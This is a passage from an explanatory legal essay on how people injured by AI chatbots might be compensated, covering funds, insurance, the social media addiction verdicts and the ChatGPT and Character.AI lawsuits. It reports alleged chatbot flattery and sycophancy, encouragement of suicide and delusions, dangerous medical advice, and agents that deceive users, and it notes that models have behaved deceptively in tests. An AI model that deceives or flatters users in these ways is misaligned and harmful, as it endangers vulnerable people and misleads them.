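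By the end of 2010, asbestos trusts had paid $17.5 billion on about 3.3 million claims, according to the US Government Accountability Office. A trust can pay much less than a claim's full value. In the early 2000s the Manville trust could afford only 5 per cent, so it paid $17,500 on a mesothelioma claim that it valued at $350,000. Claimants can apply to several trusts and still sue any company that remains solvent.

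### What has to exist first

Before any of these schemes could start, somebody had to decide which injuries counted, how claimants would show exposure, and who would pay. To establish exposure, Japan used home and work addresses, the vaccine programme uses medical records, and the British employers had measured their workers' radiation doses for years. Payers were easy to identify because factories reported their emissions and vaccine manufacturers counted their doses.

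The injury had usually been recognised before the fund was created, too. An American court had compensated a victim of vaccine-caused polio 18 years before Congress created the vaccine programme, and *Borel* came 15 years before the Manville trust opened. Funds tend to come later because companies rarely agree to pay into one until they expect lawsuits to cost them more, and because a government cannot set a sensible levy without estimating how many people will qualify. The British radiation scheme began before a court had found against the employer, but by then nobody disputed that radiation can cause cancer.

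### Injuries that are not on the list

The vaccine programme can pay for an injury that is not yet on the Table if the claimant proves on the balance of probabilities that a vaccine caused it. In *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005), a federal appeals court held that the claimant needs a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing, but not published research that supports the link. The French courts let Mr W use similar evidence against Sanofi Pasteur.

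This route has led to new injuries being added to the Table. The programme paid for shoulder injuries from badly placed injections, and for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after flu vaccination, before the government added both in 2017. More than 5,000 families also filed claims that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Officials who act as judges in the programme rejected the test cases after finding the evidence for a link very weak. The programme dismissed 4,342 petitions in 2011 and 2012, about a third of all its dismissals, and most were autism claims.

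HRSA's figures for individual vaccines suggest that the programme compensates listed injuries more often than unlisted ones, though HRSA does not report the two separately. Of the petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 that it decided, the programme compensated 86 per cent of those about flu vaccines, for which the Table now covers the most common complaints. It compensated only 25 per cent of those about the HPV vaccine, many of which alleged conditions that are not on the Table.

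About 60 per cent of awards are settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counts 1,452 successful petitions between June 2024 and November 2025. The government had not conceded 860 of them, and it settled 691 of those. A fund can therefore pay for injuries that nobody has officially recognised, but only by hearing experts and negotiating each claim, which is much of the work a fund is supposed to avoid. The programme also pays most lawyers who lose, and has spent $137 million on this so far. Without these payments, few people with an unlisted injury would find a lawyer.

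People who blame a COVID-19 vaccine for an injury have to use a different programme, which covers drugs, vaccines and devices for public health emergencies. It gives claimants one year from treatment to apply and pays no lawyers' fees (Congressional Research Service, 2026). HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports that by June 2026 officials had decided 8,004 claims, found 149 eligible (less than 2 per cent) and paid 90. The two programmes cover different products, so their rules may not explain the whole gap, but a fund that sets a strict standard of proof and pays no lawyers' fees can leave almost all claimants uncompensated.

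The health secretary can change the vaccine Table by regulation, which makes it possible to update it as research develops but also exposes it to politics. The present secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a longtime anti-vaccine activist who has begun an initiative on vaccine injuries, according to Aboulenein's *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries*. A minister with the same power over a table of AI injuries could use it to act on a distrust of chatbots or to protect their makers.

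### Charging AI companies

A fund for people like Ruth could easily establish exposure, since her account history would show how much she had used the chatbot. Deciding which injuries to list would be much harder. If the fund presumed that a chatbot had caused any psychosis that began within a month of first use, it would also pay new users who would have become psychotic in that month anyway. Fake sexual images would suit a fund better, because the image itself proves the injury and no doctor has to trace its cause.

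The government would also have to choose whom to charge and on what basis. Suppose a fund needs $30 million for psychiatric injuries, all caused by one companion app. It can charge the app's owner and a company that sells coding tools to businesses. The coding company has $900 million of revenue, 1 million users and 95 per cent of the two companies' computing power. The app's owner has $100 million of revenue, 3 million users and 5 per cent of the computing power.

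| Basis of the levy | Coding company pays | Companion company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $27 million | $3 million |
| Users | $7.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Computing power | $28.5 million | $1.5 million |

A charge based on revenue would be easy to audit, and one based on computing power would identify the largest developers before anyone was hurt, but neither measure is closely related to this injury. Of the three, a charge per user is the most closely related, for the same reason that a tax per dose suits vaccines, and a charge per hour of use would probably be better still. None of these charges rewards a companion company for being careful. Workers' compensation insurers raise premiums for employers with bad accident records, and an AI fund could do the same once it had several years of claims.

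American nuclear law avoids estimating the risk in advance by collecting money after an accident. Since 1975, the operators of all large reactors have had to share, up to a limit, any accident costs above what the reactor's own insurance covers. A similar law could make AI developers share the costs of a disaster. This would give each developer a reason to watch the others' safety, but it would not help with small injuries that are not part of one large event.

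The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, creates no compensation fund but lets member states decide whether to have one. Under Article 8(5), they may use existing schemes or create new ones for victims who cannot obtain compensation because no company can be held liable under the directive, or because those liable are insolvent or no longer exist. The money should "preferably" not come from public revenue. The article covers only people injured by a defective product, and the directive limits psychological injury to "medically recognised" damage. If the chatbot's developer had gone bankrupt, a national scheme of this kind could pay Ruth for a diagnosed illness, but not for months of grief.

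### Damage that crosses borders

A national fund also has difficulty charging a foreign company. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's freely available model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may be able to sue the local firm, but a start-up may have no money to pay them, and the American developer's liability is unsettled.

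Tran looks to nuclear power and vaccines for models of compensation. The Paris Convention on nuclear accidents makes the reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and directs every claim to it, an arrangement called channelling. The operator's insurance covers at least the first €700 million, the state where the reactor stands provides the next €500 million, and the member countries together provide another €300 million. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international scheme compensated people in poorer countries for vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault, even where local courts barely functioned.

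Tran takes four principles from these examples (strict liability, collective funds, channelling and international pools) but deliberately proposes no institution, because of several objections discussed in the article. A reactor has one obvious operator, usually a large one, whereas an AI product may involve a developer, a company that adapts its model and another that sells the result. Channelling every claim to the seller could ruin small firms. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Public money is harder to defend for AI than for vaccines, because taxpayers would cover the losses while companies kept the profits. Rivalry between the United States and China makes a treaty even less likely. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks because most of the injuries in this field, unlike a reactor accident, are neither single events nor tied to a known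 place.

### Insurance instead of a fund

Insurance leaves the claim in court and makes it more likely that a company that loses can pay. This matters a great deal when the defendant is small, but it does not help someone whose injury the law does not recognise. Insurance also affects which cases lawyers bring. Henson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, notes that claimants tend to sue insured defendants and to describe their injuries in terms that the defendants' policies cover.

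The usual insurance policies generally do not cover psychological injury from an algorithm. General liability insurance covers "bodily injury", which most American courts limit to physical harm. It also requires an accident, but people who sue over chatbots and social media often allege that the company designed its product to be addictive. Henson thinks general liability insurance probably would not cover even self-harm. Professional liability insurance often excludes bodily injury, on the assumption that general policies cover it, and cyber insurance mainly covers data breaches. Some insurers now sell AI policies, but these cover faults such as false answers or declining performance. One such insurer told Henson that its policy probably would not cover injuries of this kind.

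Henson wants insurers to sell policies that expressly cover mental harm and any self-harm that follows. Another suggestion is parametric insurance, which pays when a measurement passes an agreed level, as some flood policies do when a river rises. That works for floods because the policyholder cannot control the river. A chatbot company largely controls any figure an insurer might use, such as the number of conversations it flags as dangerous. The payment would also go to the company, not to Ruth.

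Insurers, by contrast, have mostly moved to exclude AI losses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that until recently they covered many such losses because their policies did not mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American general liability insurers use, issued optional clauses that exclude injuries "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition covers any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

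Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt the exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators to approve Verisk's clauses, but that no leading case had shown how courts would read them. Regulators had rejected fewer than 1 per cent of filings, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. In October the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Marsh has an interest in the matter because it earns its money by arranging cover, but its chief executive also pointed out that there had been very few claims so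 far.

The insurers' main worry is that one fault can injure thousands of people at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely face more than 120, so it needs little more than $120 million. If the businesses all use the same AI model and one fault would affect them all, there is a 99 per cent chance of no claims and a 1 per cent chance of 10,000, which would cost $10 billion. The average cost is $100 million in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss. Henson replies that the industry already divides large and uncertain risks among many insurers. That has worked for ships and hurricanes, although insurers had centuries of wrecks and storms to help them price those risks.

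A legislature could make insurance compulsory for AI companies, as it is for drivers. British motor insurers also pay into a fund for people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI would satisfy the EU's preference for private money and could help victims who cannot find out whose model injured them. But if insurers will not cover the largest losses, the government might have to, which would raise Tran's objection about public money again.

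## What have courts decided about injuries from social media and chatbots?

People who blame a chatbot for an illness or a death have no compensation fund to apply to, so they have to sue. Judges have made only a few early rulings on these claims, and no jury appears to have decided one. Lawsuits over social media addiction are several years ahead and have led to a jury verdict and to settlements worth billions of dollars. Lawyers on both sides of the chatbot cases are reusing the arguments from those lawsuits.

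### The first addiction verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), she testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to count the "likes" on her posts. She said that comparing herself with others had led to depression and body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. She used addiction to explain how the apps had injured her, but the injuries themselves were conditions that psychiatrists diagnose, so she did not need the court to recognise a new kind of damage.

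TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants. American internet companies usually defeat such claims with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act 1996, which protects them from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore based her case on the apps' design: endless feeds, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and beauty filters. According to *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos she saw.

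The jury had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. Under California's standard instructions, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm in more than a trivial way. It need not be the only cause. Meta pointed to medical records that indicated abuse at home, and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems, but jurors could accept all of that and still find against the company. Similarly, Ruth's lost job and earlier depression would not automatically defeat her claim. But conduct is not normally a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so jurors would still have to consider whether Ruth would have suffered the same harm without the chatbot.

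After nine days of deliberation, the jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 per cent of it to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. They split punitive damages the same way, with $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). The finding against YouTube is more surprising because the company's data showed that K.G.M. had spent only about a minute a day on YouTube Shorts, the part of the service with an endless feed, although she had used the rest of YouTube since she was six.

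Internal documents were an important part of her case. One Meta document said that to "win big with teens" the company had to attract them as "tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. The documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew it had them but, like Dow Corning's records about silicone implants, they are much weaker evidence that the product causes illness. The companies maintained throughout that nobody had proved social media causes mental illness. One jury's verdict does not settle general causation for the thousands of other claimants.

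K.G.M. won even though, by Francis McGovern's account of mass litigation, companies tend to win the early trials. She had an advantage that early asbestos claimants lacked. Newspapers began publishing Meta's internal research in 2021, five years before her trial, whereas asbestos claimants obtained the industry's letters some 40 years after executives wrote them.

Meta then asked the judge to throw out the verdict. It argued that Section 230 protected it because K.G.M. was addicted to other people's posts and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some force, since people would not scroll for hours without posts to look at. But the company alone chooses how to present those posts, and its choice can make it easier or harder to stop scrolling. The judge let the verdict stand on 9 June, as MediaPost's *Judge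 Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta and Google had already said they would appeal.

### Who receives Meta's money

Much larger sums have gone to governments. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, accusing it of designing its apps to encourage compulsive use and of misleading the public about the risks. Eight days later Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Texas made a separate agreement, and Florida and New Mexico did not join. New Mexico had already won its own case.

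Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion only if rival platforms accept similar restrictions and payments. The fixed sum averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement needed a federal judge's approval.

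| Claim | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. | $6 million | K.G.M., if the verdict survives an appeal |
| New Mexico | $375 million in fines and $567 million to reduce harm | The state |
| 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | $12.19 billion to $17.1 billion | Their governments |
| Texas | About $1 billion | The state |
| More than 3,000 injury claims | Unknown sums in the few that have settled | Those claimants only |
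| About 1,300 school district claims | Unknown sums in the few that have settled | Those districts only |

States can spend Meta's money on after-school programmes, youth mental health services and similar projects. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) says that the state's share, at least $1.5 billion, is earmarked for preventing or treating harm to young Californians, though the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it. A teenager with an eating disorder might get treatment through these programmes, but she will not get damages. If 3,000 claimants each won as much as K.G.M., they would receive $18 billion in total, about what Meta may pay the states. Many of them would lose at trial, but the comparison shows that the states obtained a sum large enough to have compensated individuals.

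The states could obtain so much because they did not have to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill. They relied on laws against deceptive and unfair business practices, and on a federal law that restricts the collection of data from children under 13. Fines under these laws can apply to each violation, so the states' bargaining power came more from Meta's millions of young users than from the number of injuries. Meta calculated that it might in theory owe $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought unlikely or impossible (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

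The settlement will also limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and block access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees otherwise. But a Stanford researcher quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) points out that it does not address infinite scroll, one of the features K.G.M.'s lawyers attacked. Only the participating governments and the courts can enforce the limits. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, a parent whose child gets around them cannot sue for a breach of the agreement, but individuals and schools can still bring their own claims.

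School districts have had mixed results with their claims. They say they have had to deal with the effects of social media on their pupils, so their loss depends on injuries to other people, as it did for the relatives in the medical negligence cases. A California appeal court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. In the federal courts, Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok settled the first school district test case in May 2026, even though the companies had chosen it themselves. The next, brought by the school district in Tucson, Arizona, was due for trial in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the companies.

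### A boy and a fictional character

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with Google and the app's two founders, in a federal court in Florida. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed most of her claims to continue. Judges at this stage assume the claimant's allegations are true and ask only whether the law would give her a remedy, so the ruling did not decide what caused Sewell's death.

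Character Technologies had argued that its chatbot was a service, to which product liability does not apply. The judge held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its defects, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The company also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gave users a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The judge let the company rely on its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

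The distinction between an app and its ideas comes from older cases about books. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to pick and eat. The mushrooms were poisonous, and both people needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. It treated the physical book as a product, but not the information in it, because strict liability for mistaken ideas might deter people from publishing.

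A lawyer can describe a social media site's endless feed without mentioning any of the posts, but a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its words. If Ruth says that her chatbot was defective because it agreed with everything she told it, she can prove that only by showing what it wrote. The company will reply that she is complaining about ideas. Courts could apply the distinction better by asking whether the fault appears across many conversations on different subjects. A tendency to agree with users whatever they believe is a property of the model, much as a weak brake is a property of a car. A single bad opinion about a book or a politician is closer to the content of the mushroom encyclopaedia.

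The parties in Garcia's case agreed to settle in January 2026, on undisclosed terms, so no appeal court will review the ruling. Other judges can follow it if they find it persuasive, but they do not have to.

### The ChatGPT cases

Most of the American claims now concern OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that 12 cases from across California be handled together, and recommended San Francisco as the location. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported this arrangement, while the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, opposed it. Their case was one of the first. The order suspended all 12 cases until a new judge took over. Each family keeps its own claim, unlike in a class action, but one judge can decide the legal questions the cases share, and the families can use the same company documents.

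The lawyers who asked for coordination represented the families of four people who had died and three who had survived. They blamed ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, imitation of human empathy, tendency to agree with users and constant availability, which they said made users dependent on it. They called the claims "a newly emerging mass tort with a paucity of appellate authority". In McGovern's terms the litigation is immature, since neither side knows what a typical claim is worth.

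Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the claimants, announced three more cases in October and expected them to join the San Francisco proceedings. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that the chatbot made them psychotic. A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause that case in favour of the California proceedings. The ruling was about which court should hear the claims and did not consider whether they were sound.

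Nearly all these claimants describe injuries that courts already recognise. Some allege that a chatbot's medical advice caused physical harm. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that it gave her a schedule for coming off the medicine keeping her alive, and accuse it of in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). That accusation is a shrewd way to avoid the mushroom case, because a chatbot can tailor its advice to one patient as a doctor does, while the encyclopaedia's publisher knew nothing about its readers.

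Claimants who sue over recognised injuries must still prove causation. The Habib family's lawyers stress that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. They have reason to stress this, because Meta used K.G.M.'s home life in its defence. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors in the next social media trials should hear about alleged violence in the claimants' homes. Jurors would find it hard to judge specific causation fairly without such evidence, though it may also help a defendant by turning them against the family.

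A claimant who was already ill faces a different difficulty. A Californian man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). OpenAI can argue that people with his condition have delusions anyway. But tort law generally holds a careless defendant liable for the full harm it causes, even if the victim was especially vulnerable. His messages are also an unusually detailed record of his illness, and may show what he believed before and after each conversation.

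### Is ChatGPT a product?

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings, although the cases are officially named the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The classification matters because strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, applies to products. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raine family argue ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

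American judges disagree about whether to classify software as a product. In 2023 a Californian judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta, reasoning that Facebook connects its users with one another and so is more like a service than a product. Later that year the federal judge in charge of the social media cases considered whether each challenged feature was a product, rather than classifying whole platforms. The court in *Garcia* took a similar approach. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California's courts should adopt her approach too, because they modernised consumer protection in a similar way a century ago.

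K.G.M.'s case suggests that the dispute matters less than lawyers' attention to it implies. In 2023 the judge overseeing the Californian social media cases rejected strict product liability but let the negligence claims continue, and K.G.M. won in negligence. Strict liability would matter most to someone injured by a chatbot that its developer had tested as thoroughly as a reasonable company would. The Raines and the other San Francisco claimants may not need it if they can prove their allegation that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate testing.

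Under either theory, claimants who attack a design usually have to show that a safer one was feasible. The National Law Review article suggests that this may be difficult for AI, quoting a 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. But claimants can compare how two versions of a model behave without understanding how either works. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of these cases, within days of releasing it, because it flattered users too much. The company went back to the previous version, which is good evidence that a less flattering design was possible. That version may still not have been safe enough, since several of the claims concern conversations with other versions of GPT-4o.

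Section 230 probably helps chatbot companies less than it has helped Meta. It protects a company from liability for information someone else provided, but no other user wrote the messages ChatGPT sent to Adam Raine. A developer could argue that its model only rearranges text written by other people, or that the user's own prompts produced the reply. The first argument would also protect a newspaper that assembled a libel from other people's sentences. The second is more plausible when a chatbot only repeats what the user typed, but most claimants don't allege that.

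### Did the company owe a duty?

Some lawsuits concern victims who never used the chatbot. One, filed on behalf of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the suit. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting.

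The common law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a student told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A Florida appeal court refused to adopt the rule in 1991, partly because it thought psychiatrists could not reliably predict violence.

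If its chatbot encouraged the gunman, OpenAI is in a weaker position than someone who only listened, because encouragement makes a crime more likely. In one respect its position is stronger than the psychologist's, because he heard the threat himself, whereas hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and no employee reads most of their conversations. A duty to act on every violent remark would require the company to monitor private messages and report many people who were writing fiction or venting. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and software correctly flags 99 per cent of planners but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Among 100 million users, it would flag 99 planners and about 100,000 harmless people. A court might reasonably require the company to stop its chatbot from helping someone who describes a plan for violence, without requiring it to warn the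 police about everyone the software flags.

When the victim is the user, the company can argue that he caused his own death. In its reply to the Raines in November 2025, OpenAI argued that their son had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, but they make exceptions. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for the death of a worker who became severely depressed after a factory accident and killed himself six years later. It reasoned that the employer had caused the depression that impaired his judgement. The Raines' case is arguably more direct, since they allege that the chatbot's messages concerned suicide itself. The repeated referrals help OpenAI less than their number suggests, because whatever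 prompted each one was also a reason to end the conversation.

Jurors can also divide the blame between the claimant and the defendant, and the effect on damages depends on the state. California reduces damages by the claimant's share of the fault. Florida does the same, but since 2023 most negligence claimants there who are more than half to blame have recovered nothing. If a jury valued Ruth's loss at $1 million and found her 60 per cent responsible because she ignored the app's warnings, she would recover $400,000 in California and nothing in Florida. The rule will be important in chatbot cases because users almost always write half of the conversation, so jurors may find them partly at fault.

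### Losses that only a state can plead

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October eight more states followed: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All eight had joined the Meta settlement seven weeks earlier. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states moved faster against OpenAI than they had against Meta. The main group sued Meta in 2023, 13 years after Instagram launched, whereas Florida sued OpenAI less than four years after ChatGPT launched.

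They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They point to ChatGPT's age rating, OpenAI's origins as a non-profit and its unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also accuse OpenAI, as they had accused Meta, of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users.

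The states cite suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice as examples of harm, which also appear in the private claims. But they also cite bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking, and autonomous AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users. Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents.

A student could not easily sue over weakened critical thinking. Suppose she has used ChatGPT for all her essays for three years and can no longer make an argument without it. She has no diagnosis and has not yet lost any money, so a court would probably not treat her loss as damage. Even if it did, she would have to prove that she would have learned to argue without the chatbot. A state avoids both problems because it is suing over what OpenAI told the public. It can present her experience as evidence that a promise of safety was misleading, and a court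 can fine the company without deciding how much worse she now reasons.

For the same reason, a victory for the states would not make weakened thinking a recognised injury. The judge might find that OpenAI had misled parents about suicide without mentioning essays. If the case settled as Meta's did, no judge would rule on the question. Many consumer laws let courts order refunds, but a refund would be small for someone with a cheap subscription, and the many people who use ChatGPT free would get nothing.

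## Can judges adapt the old rules to AI, or are new statutes needed?

Only a higher court or a legislature can change what counts as an injury for everyone, since a settlement or a fine ends just one dispute. Lawyers disagree about whether courts or legislatures should make that change for AI. Some trust judges to extend negligence and product liability, as earlier judges extended older rules to nervous shock and invasion of privacy. The European Union has written a new statute instead. American legislators have proposed many statutes but passed few.

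### The case for leaving it to judges

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement begins with the premise that English law does not treat an AI system as a person. The system cannot owe a duty or pay damages, so judges must look for a person or company that built, sold or used it carelessly, as they do in any negligence case. The statement is not binding, but judges may well follow it. In November 2019 the taskforce concluded that cryptoassets such as Bitcoin could be property. A High Court judge adopted its reasoning a month later in a case about a Bitcoin ransom, and Parliament did not confirm this by statute until 2025. But Bitcoin was an easier problem than Ruth's breakdown, because nobody doubted what the victim had lost or how.

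Lior is similarly confident in old rules and proposes reusing market-share liability. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* makes a broader case for applying negligence to foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One such model may tutor a child, write software and answer medical questions, so a rule designed for a particular trade or product will fit only some of what it does. Negligence applies to all of it because the court has to decide only whether the developer took reasonable care.

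Some scholars would rather treat a model like an employee, whose employer must pay for the employee's wrongs even if the employer was careful. Ramakrishnan offers a counterexample. A user tells one of a company's models that she is suicidal. A week later she asks another of its models about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second model had no record of the earlier conversation, so it acted reasonably, and the company might escape liability under the employee theory. Yet the company could have passed the warning from one model to the other. The question is whether the company was careless, which negligence law already addresses.

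Negligence has gaps, however, which Ramakrishnan calls "remedial black holes". Suppose a user tells a model to keep an online shop profitable, and it does so by defrauding a stranger. The developer would probably owe the stranger nothing, because negligence law rarely protects people from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan compares this with the case of a stock trader whose escaped parrot repeats what sound like market tips. People who lost money by following the tips could not sue the trader. Existing doctrine treats the two cases the same way, although hardly anyone would consider them similar. A child whom a chatbot drew into sexual conversations might also have no negligence claim for severe distress, because American courts allow such claims only in narrow circumstances.

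Ramakrishnan would fill these gaps with a new duty on developers to take care not to release a model that behaves in ways that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did the same. The duty would cover fraud and the outrageous infliction of distress, but not every kind of emotional harm. Ramakrishnan warns that a general duty to avoid causing distress could make developers liable for withdrawing a model that users had grown attached to, as some had to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even under this proposal, the law would therefore not recognise Ruth's grief over a withdrawn companion as an injury.

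The article's other main proposal is a malfunction doctrine. If a model encouraged suicide or confirmed the delusions of an obviously psychotic user, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what the company had done wrong. This resembles the inference that helped the unconscious patient in *Ybarra*. It would spare Ruth an expensive argument about how the company had trained and tested its model, but she would still have to prove that the chatbot's replies made her ill.

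Ramakrishnan gives several reasons why judges could create the new duty without waiting for a legislature. One is that leading developers promised governments they would guard against such behaviour. That is a weak basis for a duty, because few victims will have relied on the promises, as Ramakrishnan accepts, and a company that promised nothing might owe no duty. A 2023 decision by New York's highest court offers better support. It let fraud victims sue an investment bank that should have known one of its employees was likely to defraud people. A developer has a closer connection to its model than a bank has to an employee, because it made the model, and leading models have already behaved deceptively in tests.

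Ramakrishnan also concedes that liability can discourage developers from studying their models' risks, the problem Margaret Berger's scheme was meant to solve. For that reason, Ramakrishnan wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt, but judges cannot arrange such checks.

### One rule or several?

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that most of the relevant rules do not depend on what went on inside the model, so courts can apply them even when nobody can explain why an AI system produced a particular answer. A court can decide from what happened whether a company's conduct was reasonable, or whether a design was safe enough, just as judges held a farmer liable for his burning hayrick without needing to understand his state of mind.

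Abraham and Sharkey see a harder choice between one rule for all AI and several. Over the centuries the common law has replaced many special rules with a general standard of reasonable care. They think AI requires a partial return to separate rules, with negligence for some uses, product liability or strict liability for others, and special statutes where those work badly. Britain already has one such statute, a 2018 act that requires the insurer of a self-driving car to compensate people injured in an accident the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

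Separate rules for different uses work well when a system has a single use, like a car or a drug pump, but they are harder to apply to a chatbot. In one conversation, a student may ask for help with an essay, ask about a rash, and confide that he wants to die. If each use had its own rule, lawyers would argue over which part of the conversation had injured him. Ramakrishnan's single standard avoids that dispute, although what counts as reasonable care would still vary with the use.

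The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the common law American judges often cite, may influence the outcome. In October 2024 it began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. The institute is writing "principles" rather than a restatement of existing case law. It usually addresses principles to legislatures and agencies, but also uses them to guide courts in areas with little settled law. A draft does not become the institute's position until its council and members approve it.

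### What the EU directive covers

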